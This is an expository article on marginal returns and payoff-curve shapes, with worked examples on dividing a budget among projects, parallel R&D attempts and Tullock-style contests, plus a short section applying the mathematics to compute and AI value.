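# Diminishing returns, convex payoffs and the incentive to concentrate resources

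## Marginal returns and the shape of a payoff curve

The *marginal return* on a resource is the extra output or payoff from one more unit of it. The resource can be labour, money, land or the computing work that goes into an AI system. When the marginal return falls as the resource grows, somebody who already has a lot in one place gains little by adding more there, and will usually do better to put the next unit elsewhere. When it rises, the next unit adds the most where there is already the most, so there is a reason to concentrate resources. Whether returns fall or rise also affects whether rivals gain by building a dominant position, and economists have used the distinction to study monopolies, conflicts, fortunes and, more recently, competition among companies that build AI.

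### The basic shapes

The marginal return is the slope of the curve when payoff is plotted against the amount of resource. A *concave* payoff curve flattens as it rises, because its marginal return falls (diminishing returns). A *convex* one gets steeper, because its marginal return rises (increasing returns). A *linear* payoff has the same marginal return everywhere. An *S-shaped* payoff is convex at low levels of the resource and concave at high levels, so the first units add almost nothing, the middle units add a lot, and later units add less and less.

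In calculus, the marginal return is the first derivative, f′(x), and the second derivative, f″(x), is the rate at which the marginal return changes. The payoff is concave if f″ is negative, convex if it is positive, and linear if it is zero throughout. For an S-shaped payoff, f″ starts positive and turns negative at the inflection point. Some payoffs have kinks, where no second derivative exists, so a geometrical definition works better for them. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* calls a function concave if no line segment joining two points on its graph lies above the graph, and convex if no such segment lies below it, so a straight line is both.

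Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, and the payoff from using x of them could be √x, x or x². The first unit is worth exactly 1 in all three cases, but the value of each later unit depends on which payoff applies.

| | √x (concave) | x (linear) | x² (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative | −1/(4x^(3/2)) | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff from the 1st unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff from the 100th unit | 0.05 | 1 | 199 |
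| Payoff from the first 50 units | 7.07 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Payoff from the second 50 units | 2.93 | 50 | 7,500 |
| Payoff from all 100 units | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

### Where the idea came from

The idea of diminishing returns began with farming. Cannan (1892), *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15*, translates a passage from remarks that the French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot wrote in 1767 on a prize essay about taxation. Turgot wrote that seed thrown on unprepared soil is almost entirely lost. Tilling once improves the crop, and a second and third tilling may multiply it by four or even ten, far more than the spending has grown. Past a certain point, more spending adds less and less to the crop until it adds nothing, so a graph of the crop against spending would be an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

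The English economists reached the idea without Turgot's influence. Wheat averaged 45 shillings a quarter (a measure of grain) in the 1770s and more than 99 shillings in 1810–14, and farmers began cultivating poor land to profit from the higher price. In 1815, while Parliament was debating corn imports, Edward West, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo each published a version of the law. Ricardo illustrated it with figures in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). A tenant who spends £1,000 on his land gets 100 quarters of wheat. A second £1,000 spent on the same land adds 85 quarters, and a third adds 75. Moving to worse land has a similar effect. In another of Ricardo's examples, equal spending on three grades of land yields 100, 90 and 80 quarters.

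Historians do not quite agree on who first stated the law of diminishing returns. Cannan found no trace of it in the first edition of Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, and thought that the Scottish writer James Anderson had believed something close to the opposite. Argemí (2002), in *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy*, names Anderson as the first to explain clearly that returns fall as farming spreads to worse land, and Turgot as the first to state clearly that they fall as more work is put into the same land. Both accounts of Anderson may be right, because they rest on different books, one from 1777 and one from 1801.

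West, Malthus and Ricardo also wrongly inferred that farming yields less and less for each unit of work as a country grows richer, despite better methods. Cannan pointed out that a steadily smaller share of the population had been producing the food. Diminishing returns describe movement along one curve, while a better plough or a new crop rotation lifts the whole curve. Marshall's wording of the law in *Principles of Economics* (1890) accounts for this by making an exception for any improvement in the arts of agriculture.

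Marshall paired the law of diminishing return with a law of increasing return. He argued that more labour and capital generally lead to better organisation, which makes the labour and capital more efficient. In his view, nature's part in production tends to diminishing returns and the human part to increasing returns. In his example of blanket making, raising more wool gets harder as the quantity grows, while weaving it gets easier in a country whose blanket trade is still small. The two tendencies may cancel out, so that twice the effort gives twice the blankets.

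Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, complains that even the economists most responsible for the law of diminishing returns defined it loosely, offered weak proofs of it and rarely gave evidence. West, for example, wrote that each equal addition of work yields a smaller return than the one before, which describes marginal returns, while Marshall wrote of a "less than proportionate increase" in produce, which compares percentages. Suppose a field gives 100 sacks with no work at all and one more sack for every hour of work. Marginal returns don't diminish, because every hour adds the same amount, but doubling the work from 100 hours to 200 raises the crop only from 200 sacks to 300, which is less than proportionate.

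### What diminishing returns do not imply

Diminishing returns concern adding more of one input while the others stay fixed, as when a bakery with a single oven hires more bakers. *Returns to scale* concern increasing all the inputs together, as when the bakery doubles its bakers, ovens and floor space. A bakery can have diminishing returns to each input and still have increasing returns to scale. Suppose its output is L^0.6 × K^0.6, where L is the number of bakers and K the number of ovens (a Cobb–Douglas production function). Doubling either the bakers or the ovens alone multiplies output by 1.52, but doubling both multiplies it by 2.30. The fact that each extra baker adds less therefore doesn't show that big bakeries are inefficient.

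Diminishing returns can still be positive. Under √x, the hundredth unit adds a little output. Returns become negative where f′ falls below zero and more input reduces total output, for instance when so many bakers crowd around the oven that the bread burns.

A concave curve need not have a ceiling. Some have one, such as 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. But logarithms and power laws with an exponent between 0 and 1 rise for ever. A logarithm adds the same amount each time the resource grows tenfold. Under x^0.1, doubling the payoff takes 1,024 times the resource, which may be prohibitive, but a large enough quantity can still reach any level of payoff. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore suggests that the next gain of the same size will take more of the resource than the last, but it doesn't establish whether progress will stop.

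### Jensen's inequality

Suppose somebody can take 50 units for certain or flip a coin for 0 or 100. Both options average 50 units, but the average payoff depends on the curve. If the payoff from x units is √x, the certain 50 units give about 7.07, while the flip gives 0 or 10, an average of 5. If the payoff is x, both options average 50. If it is x², the certain 50 units give 2,500 and the flip averages 5,000.

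Jensen's inequality gives the general result. If the payoff function f is concave, then E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]), where X is the uncertain amount and E is the average. This means the average payoff is never higher than the payoff at the average amount. If f is convex, the inequality reverses to E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]). For example, a person with the payoff √x would accept a guaranteed 25 units in place of a coin flip between 0 and 100 units, while a person with the payoff x² would want at least 70.7. The same inequality applies to any kind of unevenness, whether across months, people or the outcomes of a gamble.

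With an S-shaped payoff, whether a gamble is better than a guaranteed amount with the same average depends on where the amounts fall on the curve. A student who needs 60 marks to pass fails with a guaranteed 50 but has an even chance of passing with a coin flip between 0 and 100. If the pass mark were 40, the guaranteed 50 would be better.

### Four curves

Arguments about concentration often run several different curves together. A bakery has at least four.

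- **Resources to output.** With one oven, the second baker adds a good many loaves and the tenth hardly any, so this curve is concave.
- **Relative strength to winning.** Two bakeries bid to supply a school. If their offers are nearly equal, a slightly better loaf can decide the whole contract. If one is already far better, further improvement wins it nothing more. The chance of winning is S-shaped in the bakery's advantage over its rival.
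- **Output to money.** A supermarket chain will sign only with a bakery that can stock all its branches. The last few hundred loaves of daily capacity may then bring in more than all the earlier ones did, which makes the curve convex over that range.
- **Resources to the owner's satisfaction.** The first thousand pounds of profit pays the rent and the hundredth thousand buys a slightly nicer car. This curve is usually concave, and economists call people with such a curve risk-averse, since they would turn down the coin flip above.

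The curvature of one of these curves does not determine the curvature of the others. The baker may face diminishing returns in the kitchen and, at the same time and with the same flour, increasing returns in the contract with the supermarket.

Even for a single stage, the shape of the curve depends on what one measures. With 100 metres of fence a farmer can enclose a square field with sides of 25 metres and an area of 625 square metres. With 200 metres the sides are 50 metres and the area is 2,500 square metres. The side of the field is linear in the fence, and the area is convex. Changing metres to feet would alter neither shape, because that only multiplies everything by a constant. The axes of a chart can also mislead. A logarithm looks like a straight line when the horizontal axis goes up in powers of ten, though each step along that axis is ten times as large as the one before. Money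 is a particularly awkward measure. Marshall called it "a tempting, but a dangerous resource" to measure both outlay and output in money, because the comparison easily turns into an estimate of the rate of profit. Profit depends on prices, which can change when productive power has not.

### Combining curves

In practice one curve feeds another: resources produce output, and the output earns money. If f is the first stage and g the second, the whole process is g(f(x)), and its second derivative is

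(g∘f)″ = g″(f)·f′² + g′(f)·f″.

The first term reflects the curvature of the second stage, and the other term reflects the curvature of the first. If g is rising, so that g′ is positive, two concave stages make a concave whole and two convex stages make a convex one. This can fail when g is not always rising. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I*, a university textbook, gives the example of x² followed by |x − 1|. Both are convex, but the result, |x² − 1|, is not, because |x − 1| falls before it rises.

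When a concave stage feeds a convex one, the two terms have opposite signs, and the larger one determines whether the combined curve is concave or convex. If output is the square root of the resource x and money is the square of output, the terms are 1/(2x) and −1/(2x). They cancel, and money is proportional to the resource. If money is instead the cube of output, it equals x^1.5, which is convex. So a firm with steeply diminishing returns in production can still have increasing returns in income.

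The case that comes up most with AI has a logarithm in the first stage and an exponential in the second. Let C be *compute*, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, and let capability be a·ln(C), with a positive. This is a rough stand-in for the fitted formulas known as scaling laws. Let the value of capability be e^(b·capability), with b positive too. Then

value = e^(b·a·ln C) = C^(ab).

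The second derivative is ab(ab − 1)C^(ab−2), which has the same sign as ab − 1, so value is strictly convex in compute only if ab exceeds 1. Consistent with this, Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists the powers of a positive number as convex for exponents of 1 or more. The three columns of the table above show the cases where ab is ½, 1 and 2. The product ab is also the *elasticity* of value with respect to compute, the percentage change in value for a one per cent change in compute.

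An exponential second stage therefore does not guarantee that value is convex in compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of capability. Value is then convex in compute only if each point multiplies value by more than ten. If each point only triples value, ab is about 0.48, and compute has diminishing returns much like those of the square root, even though value grows exponentially with capability.

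Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a claim of this form in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Taken literally, the second claim is stronger than the formula above, where b is fixed. If b in effect grows without limit as capability rises, ab eventually exceeds 1, however small a is, and value is convex in compute from then on. How soon that happens depends on a and b, and "super-exponential" doesn't determine either. Altman's claim is also about value to society as a whole, and a model's developer collects only the part that its customers pay for.

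## Dividing a fixed budget: when to spread and when to concentrate

A decision-maker with no rivals has a fixed budget to divide among several projects and wants the largest total payoff. If each project's payoff depends only on its own funding, the shape of the payoff curves determines how many projects to fund and how much to give each.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose the last pound spent on project A added 3 to the total and the last pound spent on project B added 5. Moving a pound from A to B gains about 2. If both payoffs are concave, each move raises the marginal return in A and lowers it in B, so the gap narrows, and moving more money gains nothing once the two returns are equal. The best division therefore gives every funded project the same marginal return. A project gets nothing if even its first pound would add less than that.

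The problem is to maximise Σfᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σxᵢ = B, where B is the budget, xᵢ is the amount that project i gets and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the project's payoff. With concave payoffs, a division is best if there is a number λ such that fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every funded project and fᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every unfunded one. One more unit of budget would add roughly λ to the total payoff.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the rule to different classes of security work, with payoffs of the form A(1 − e^(−κx)), where A is the most a class can yield and κ is how quickly its payoff approaches that limit. The marginal return starts at Aκ, and a funded class gets ln(Aκ/λ)/κ, where λ is the marginal return that all funded classes share. If κ is 0.05 for three classes and A is 100, 60 and 10, a budget of 40 units splits into 25.1, 14.9 and 0. The weakest class gets nothing until the budget passes about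 82 units, because until then the next unit yields more in the other two.

If the budget comes in whole units, such as members of staff, the decision-maker can assign them one at a time, always to the project where the next one adds the most. *Resource allocation problems with expensive function evaluations* (2021) shows that this method finds the best division when returns diminish. The decision-maker doesn't need to look ahead, because no later unit will add more to any project than the current one does.

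### Convex payoffs

With four identical projects and 100 units, the best division depends on the curve.

| | √x (concave) | x (linear) | x² (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units to each of four projects | 20 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 50 units to each of two projects | 14.1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All 100 units to one project | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

With a payoff of x², moving a unit from one project to another raises the marginal return of the project that gains it and lowers that of the project that loses it. Each further move in the same direction widens the gap between the two returns, so the total payoff is highest when one project has everything. Economists call this a *corner solution*, because some of the shares are at their limit of zero.

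If each of the four projects gets 25 units, they all have a marginal return of 50. This satisfies the rule of equal marginal returns, but it is the worst possible division. Law proves the general result in *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, where conservationists moving endangered animals such as black rhinos between reserves must decide how many to move and how much to spend on each. If the return on each animal is convex in spending, an equal split among several animals is the worst way to divide the money among them, and the best plan is to move only one.

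When the projects differ, the whole budget should go to the one that returns the most when given all of it, which may not be the one that returns the most from a small amount. Suppose one project returns 3x from x units and another returns x²/10. With 20 units, the first returns 60 and the second 40. With 100 units, they return 300 and 1,000. Somebody who allocated the 100 units one at a time, each to the project where it would add more, would put all of them into the first project and end up with 700 less than the second would have returned.

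### Heavy concentration under mild diminishing returns

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the budget, but not necessarily to spread it evenly. Suppose project i pays wᵢxᵢ^a, where wᵢ is its productivity and a is between 0 and 1. Setting the marginal returns equal gives

a·wᵢ·xᵢ^(a−1) = λ, so xᵢ is proportional to wᵢ^(1/(1−a)).

As a approaches 1, returns diminish more slowly and the exponent 1/(1−a) grows without limit, so a small advantage in productivity leads to a large advantage in funding.

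| a | Budget of a project twice as productive | Budget of a project 10% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 times as large | 1.11 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1.21 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 1.61 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 2.59 times |

At a = 0.9, doubling a project's budget reduces its marginal return by only 7%. A project that is twice as productive as another therefore needs a vastly larger budget before their marginal returns are equal.

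A poor division may reduce output only slightly, though. With two projects at a = 0.9, one of them 10% more productive, the best split of 100 units is 72 to 28, but it yields only 1% more than an even split. If one project is twice as productive, the best split yields 24% more than an even one, and giving everything to the better project yields almost exactly as much as the best split.

Economists use the same formula to work out how many workers each firm in an economy should have. In *Some Pleasant Development Economics Arithmetic*, Hopenhayn (2011) gives the logarithm of a firm's best number of workers as a constant plus 1/(1−α) times the logarithm of its productivity, where α corresponds to a. Fukui (2025) teaches the same relationship in *Labor Reallocation and Misallocation* and notes that it implies equally large responses to good and bad productivity shocks.

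The result changes if a firm has to cut its price to sell more. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) gives the exponent on productivity as 1/(μ−ν), where ν is returns to scale and μ is the ratio of price to marginal cost. If ν is 0.9 and price equals marginal cost, a firm that is twice as productive uses 1,024 times the inputs. If price is 20% above marginal cost, it uses only about ten times as much. Production has the same mild diminishing returns in both cases, but in the second, revenue grows more slowly than output.

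### S-shaped payoffs and minimum scale

Many projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose we have a budget of 100 units to divide among plenty of identical projects, and a project that receives x units succeeds with probability f(x) = x²/(x²+400).

| Projects | Units each | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.50 |
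| 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.18 |

The best project size is the one with the highest average return, f(x)/x. Here the average return is x/(x²+400), which peaks at x = 20, at 0.025 successes per unit. No project can return more than that per unit, so 100 units can produce at most 2.5 successes, which five projects of 20 units achieve.

The average return rises as long as the next unit adds more than the average so far, and falls once it adds less, so at the peak the marginal and average returns are equal, f′(t) = f(t)/t. On a graph, t is the point where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve. It lies past the inflection point, which is at about 11.5 units in this example, so a project funded at t already has diminishing returns. If projects have some chance of success without any funding, only the improvement over f(0) counts, and *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style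 Objectives* (2022) derives the condition f(y) − f(0) = y·f′(y).

A fixed cost has much the same effect. Moving a rhino requires paying for transport before any further spending helps the animal. If transport costs d and the return after that is K(x−d)^s, with s between 0 and 1, Law finds that the ideal spending per animal is d/(1−s). With a budget of 100 and a transport cost of 10, this means spending 20 on each of five animals if s is 0.5, but all 100 on one animal if s is 0.9. Without the transport cost, it would be best to spread the money over as many animals as possible. If each animal instead needs some minimum amount and gains nothing beyond it, the best plan is to spend exactly that minimum on as many animals as the budget covers.

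Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, give several reasons to expect S-shaped payoffs. The first few vaccinations in a town protect hardly anybody else, the next ones can stop an outbreak, and the last ones add little because the disease has stopped spreading. A hundred thousand dollars has almost no chance of producing a sophisticated invention. They also cite data on 4,274 lines of business within firms, in which the chance of obtaining a patent is S-shaped in research spending. These data compare different businesses, so they don't prove that any one business would follow the same curve if it spent more.

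Budgets seldom divide neatly into projects of the ideal size. In the example above, a budget of 28 units should all go to one project, but a budget of 29 should be split equally between two. Adding one unit to the budget therefore cuts the first project's funding by almost half. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that for some S-shaped curves there is a range of budgets in between, where both projects get money but in unequal amounts, and the larger amount shrinks as the budget grows. Once equal shares are best for two identical projects, they remain best for every larger budget.

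When the projects differ, one can lose all its funding as the budget grows, then regain some as the budget grows further. In one of their examples, the larger project needs twice as much money as the smaller one to produce 1.8 times the payoff. The smaller project gets everything while the budget is below 1.13. The two share the budget between 1.13 and 1.24, and the larger project gets everything between 1.24 and 1.63. Above 1.63, the smaller project gets money again.

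The S-shape matters less for a funder with a large budget. In the example with 20-unit projects, 200 units bring five expected successes and 400 bring ten, so expected successes grow roughly in proportion to the budget, even though each project starts with increasing returns. Returns begin to diminish when the funder runs out of new projects and has to give more than 20 units to existing ones. A funder with only 5 units has increasing returns and might do well to pool its budget with another funder's.

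### Parallel attempts when only the best counts

So far, every project's payoff has counted towards the total. But sometimes only the best result is useful, such as when several teams design the same part and the company will build only one design.

Suppose that the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The expected quality of the best of n attempts is

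1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. When it is, it beats the previous best by 1 on average, because draws from an exponential distribution that exceed a threshold do so by the same average amount, whatever the threshold. So the nth attempt adds 1/n to the expected best. Ten attempts give an expected best of 2.93, and a hundred give only 5.19. If each attempt costs 0.12, the best number to make is eight, since the eighth adds 0.125 and the ninth would add only 0.111.

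The numbers differ for other distributions, but each further independent attempt from the same distribution always adds less on average than the one before, provided the distribution's average is finite. A new attempt helps only if it beats the best result so far, which gets harder to beat as attempts accumulate.

With a fixed budget, more attempts mean less money for each, so spreading the money works better when cheap attempts are nearly as good as expensive ones. Suppose the average quality of an attempt is proportional to y^a, where y is the money spent on it. If a is 1, one large attempt is best. If a is 0.5, two attempts are best, but their expected best result is only 6% higher than that of a single attempt. If a is 0.2, the best number is around eighty, and the expected best result is about twice that of a single attempt.

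Nelson studied this problem for the US Air Force in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He recommended parallel projects most clearly where the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Any other design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish only one, choosing a good design if there is one. The table follows from these assumptions, and its last column adds $1 million for each month of development.

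| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |

The second prototype is worth building even if saving time has no value. It costs $10 million but raises the chance of a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. The third raises the chance to 78%, which saves $7.2 million in development costs, so it is worth building only if the Air Force also values the time it saves.

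Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first is poor. With up to three prototypes in a row, the expected cost is $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months. On these figures, building them one after another is the cheapest plan if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. It is even more attractive if engineers learn from each failure.

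The calculations also assume that the designs fail independently. If they all depend on the same untested engine, a second prototype adds much less than the table implies. The American atomic bomb programme avoided some of this risk by using different physical processes. It initially supported five ways of producing the fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that their perceived ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing only one at the start would have been risky.

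Research can also produce several useful results of very unequal value. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profit. He simulated research as random dart throws at a board with 100 payoffs, most small and a few huge, where hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, profit was highest at 100 throws, the most he tried. At $6,000 a throw, it was highest at 50 throws, and at $8,000, at 20. The exact numbers are unreliable, because a few lucky hits on the largest payoffs can change the average over his 40 simulated boards.

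### Unknown curves, whole projects and complementary inputs

In practice, the decision-maker rarely knows the payoff curves, but diminishing returns make them easier to learn. *An adaptive stochastic optimization algorithm for resource allocation* (2019) studies someone who repeatedly divides a budget among uses with unknown concave payoffs. They can use the results of earlier rounds to work towards the best division, because a small shift towards the use with the higher marginal return always improves the division.

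With an S-shaped payoff, a small trial can understate the average return at a larger scale. In the earlier example, a pilot project of 2 units has an average return of 0.005 per unit, a fifth of the average at 20 units. A funder who judged projects by their pilots might reject all of them.

Uncertainty about how much a project needs also changes the shape of its expected payoff. If a project is known to need exactly 20 units, 19 units are worthless. If the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, each unit up to 40 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The expected payoff is then linear in that range, so the funder loses nothing on average by spreading the money thinly.

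Indivisible projects make a budget hard to divide even when the payoffs are known. Suppose the budget is 100 units. One project needs 60 and returns 90, and two others each need 50 and return 70. The first project has the best return per unit, but choosing it leaves 40 units, which is too few for either of the others. The other two together return 140. Comparing every combination is easy with a few projects, but each additional project doubles the number of combinations.

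All of these rules also assume that one project's payoff doesn't depend on what another gets. This fails for bakers and ovens, because bakers without an oven produce nothing. Take the bakery from the previous section, with output L^0.6 × K^0.6, and suppose a baker and an oven each cost one unit. Spending 100 units on 50 bakers and 50 ovens for one bakery produces 109. Dividing the budget equally between two such bakeries produces 95, and spending it all on bakers produces nothing. The best plan is to concentrate the budget on one bakery and divide it evenly between bakers and ovens. Splitting training compute between a larger AI model and more data is a similar problem.

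### The largest total and the individual owner

If the projects belong to different people, the division with the largest total may be bad for some of them. Suppose one owner's payoff from x units is 2√x and another's is √x. Giving 80 of 100 units to the first owner and 20 to the second produces the largest total payoff, 22.4. An even split lowers the total to 21.2 but raises the second owner's payoff from 4.5 to 7.1.

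With four owners and the payoff x², the conflict is much sharper. Giving one owner the whole budget produces the largest total but leaves the other three with nothing, when equal shares would have given each 625. If the payoff is money, the owner who gets everything can pay each of the others 2,500, and all four end up better off than with equal shares. If the payoff is health, as when only one of four towns gets a scarce drug, no such payment can give the other towns the health they missed.

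Owners who act separately can also spend too much in total. In the earlier example of parallel attempts with exponential quality, if each attempt costs 0.3, three attempts are best overall. Their expected best result is 1.83 and they cost 0.9, which leaves a surplus of 0.93. Suppose instead that a separate firm makes each attempt, and the firm with the best result keeps the full value of that result. Each firm has an equal chance of winning, so joining is worthwhile as long as the expected best result, divided by the number of firms, is at least 0.3. Nine firms join. Their expected best result is 2.83, but they spend 2.7, which leaves a surplus of 0.13. Each new firm counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although most of that chance comes at the expense of the other firms.

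*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a similar conclusion with a probability model of research. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much. They can also duplicate too little because, as Scherer points out, inventors seldom collect the full value of what they invent. If the winner in the example kept only a third of the value, only one firm would try, although three attempts would still be best overall.

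## Contests: spending to beat a rival

When two companies lobby for the same licence, each pound one spends lowers the other's chance of getting it, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Economists call this a *contest*. Corchón's *The theory of contests* also lists elections, lawsuits, wars, patent races and bids to host the Olympic Games as examples. A *contest success function* is a formula for calculating each rival's chance of winning from what all the rivals spend, or each rival's share if they can divide the prize.

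### The ratio contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the most widely used formula in 1980. If one side spends x and its rival spends y, the first side wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending, as if each pound bought a lottery ticket. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3. If neither side spends anything, modellers usually give each an even chance.

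If the rival's spending is fixed, a side has diminishing returns at every level of spending when m is 1 or less. When m is above 1, its chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as its spending rises. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, puts the inflection point where the chance of winning is (m − 1)/2m. At m = 3 this is one third, which a side reaches when it spends 79% as much as its rival.

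Suppose the prize is worth V to each side. The first side's expected payoff is pV − x, so it should keep spending until the next pound adds only a pound to its expected prize:

m·V·x^(m−1)·y^m / (x^m + y^m)² = 1.

Two identical sides will spend the same amount, and setting y = x reduces the left-hand side to mV/(4x). Each side therefore spends mV/4, for a total of mV/2. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own spending.

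With a prize of £100 and m = 1, each side spends £25 and has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of £25. If neither spent anything, their chances would still be even and each would have an expected payoff of £50. But they can't keep their spending at zero without an agreement, because either side could then win the whole prize by spending a single pound. Even if both spend £10, spending one more pound adds about £2.50 to a side's expected prize. Economists call the fraction of the prize's value that the contestants spend competing for it *dissipation*, which is 50% in this example.

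With n identical contestants, each spends m(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend m(n − 1)V/n. At m = 1, ten contestants competing for a prize of 100 spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Each contestant spends less as the field grows, but the total rises. Corchón also considers people who can choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. If the work pays 1, ten people enter, since each then expects a net payoff of 100/10² = 1 from the contest, the same as from working.

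### When the contest is highly decisive

With two sides, the formula fails once m exceeds 2. At m = 3, each side would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, losing 25 on average. Either side would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spends nothing, the other needs only a token amount to win, and the first can then respond by spending slightly more, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

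The sides have to be unpredictable instead. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that an equilibrium exists in which both sides choose their spending at random. In one of its examples, m is 3, the prize is worth three units, and the sides can spend only whole units. Each spends 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Total spending averages 2.57 units, or 86% of the prize. About 18% of the time, both sides spend 2 units and together spend more than the prize is worth.

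The two sides' combined spending can't exceed the value of the prize on average in any equilibrium, however large m is. Either side can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so neither has a negative expected payoff. Their expected payoffs add up to the value of the prize minus their expected total spending, so that difference can't be negative. Baye and colleagues also prove a lower limit for equilibria in which both sides follow the same strategy. If m is above 2 and the prize is worth Q times the smallest unit of spending, with Q above 2, the two sides together spend at least 1 − 2/Q of the prize's value on average. If they can spend any amount, their total spending equals the prize's value on average.

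As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the higher spender always wins and both sides pay. Each side then picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and V equally likely. Against such a rival, spending x wins with probability x/V, so the expected prize equals the amount spent, and no amount in that range does better than another. Each side spends V/2 on average. Randomising is also the usual solution to the Colonel Blotto game, in which rivals divide fixed budgets among several contests at once. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains that a rival could exploit any predictable division.

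### An experiment with two levels of decisiveness

In 1989 Millner and Pratt tested the ratio contest, with m = 1 and m = 3, on people competing for an $8 prize. The participants spent laboratory money, worth ten cents a unit, and could add to their spending during a short interval. Baye and colleagues tabulate the results.

| | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person predicted by the formula | $2.00 | $6.00 |
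| Average spending per person | $2.24 | $3.34 |
| Dissipation predicted by the formula | 50% | 150% |
| Average dissipation | 56% | 84% |
| Observations | 146 | 100 |

The prediction of 150% at m = 3 came from applying mV/4 where it doesn't hold, so it overstates the gap between the participants' spending and the theory. Two people who each spent $6 for an even chance of $8 would lose $2 on average, and either could avoid the loss by spending nothing. The prize was worth 80 laboratory units, so the correct prediction was between 97.5% and 100%.

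The participants still spent somewhat less than that. Millner and Pratt rounded payments to the nearest 25 cents, which effectively made the units coarser and lowered the bottom of the predicted range to about 94%. Baye and colleagues calculate that the observed 84% doesn't differ significantly from this, and suggest that risk aversion might explain the remaining gap. The experiment is also an imperfect test, because the theory assumes both sides commit their money at the same moment. But it does support the prediction that people spend more when spending is more decisive.

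### Why diminishing returns do not end the waste

Diminishing returns reduce spending in a contest. At m = 0.5, two identical sides spend a total of only 25 on a prize of 100. But if one side raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, its rival's chance falls from 50% to 40%, so the two together gain nothing. Identical sides spend equal amounts, so however much they spend, each still has a 50% chance of winning.

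Whether the money is wasted depends on what it buys. Rival lobbyists may produce nothing useful to anyone else, while rival researchers may make discoveries that are valuable whoever wins. Corchón treats the two kinds of contest separately because a government might want to stop one and subsidise the other.

With many contestants, diminishing returns may hardly reduce the waste. In *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, Cornes and Hartley (2001) assume that a contestant who spends x earns a score f(x), and that each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total score. The ratio contest is the case where f(x) = x^m. The table gives total spending on a prize of 100 for three choices of f, two of which have diminishing returns.

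| Identical contestants | Score x | Score √x | Score √(x+1) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 62 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.5 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 50 | 98 |

The difference comes from the elasticity of the score. Under √x, spending 1% more always raises the score by about 0.5%, so dissipation never exceeds a half. Under √(x+1) − 1, the elasticity is also close to 0.5 for large amounts, but it approaches 1 for small ones. With many contestants, each spends so little that the score curve is nearly straight in that range, and the contest works like a lottery.

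Cornes and Hartley prove that a large enough group of identical contestants with diminishing returns will together spend almost the full value of the prize, provided that the marginal return at zero spending is finite. Under √x it is infinite, which they consider economically implausible. They attribute the low total spending under √x to this property of the formula, not to diminishing returns in general.

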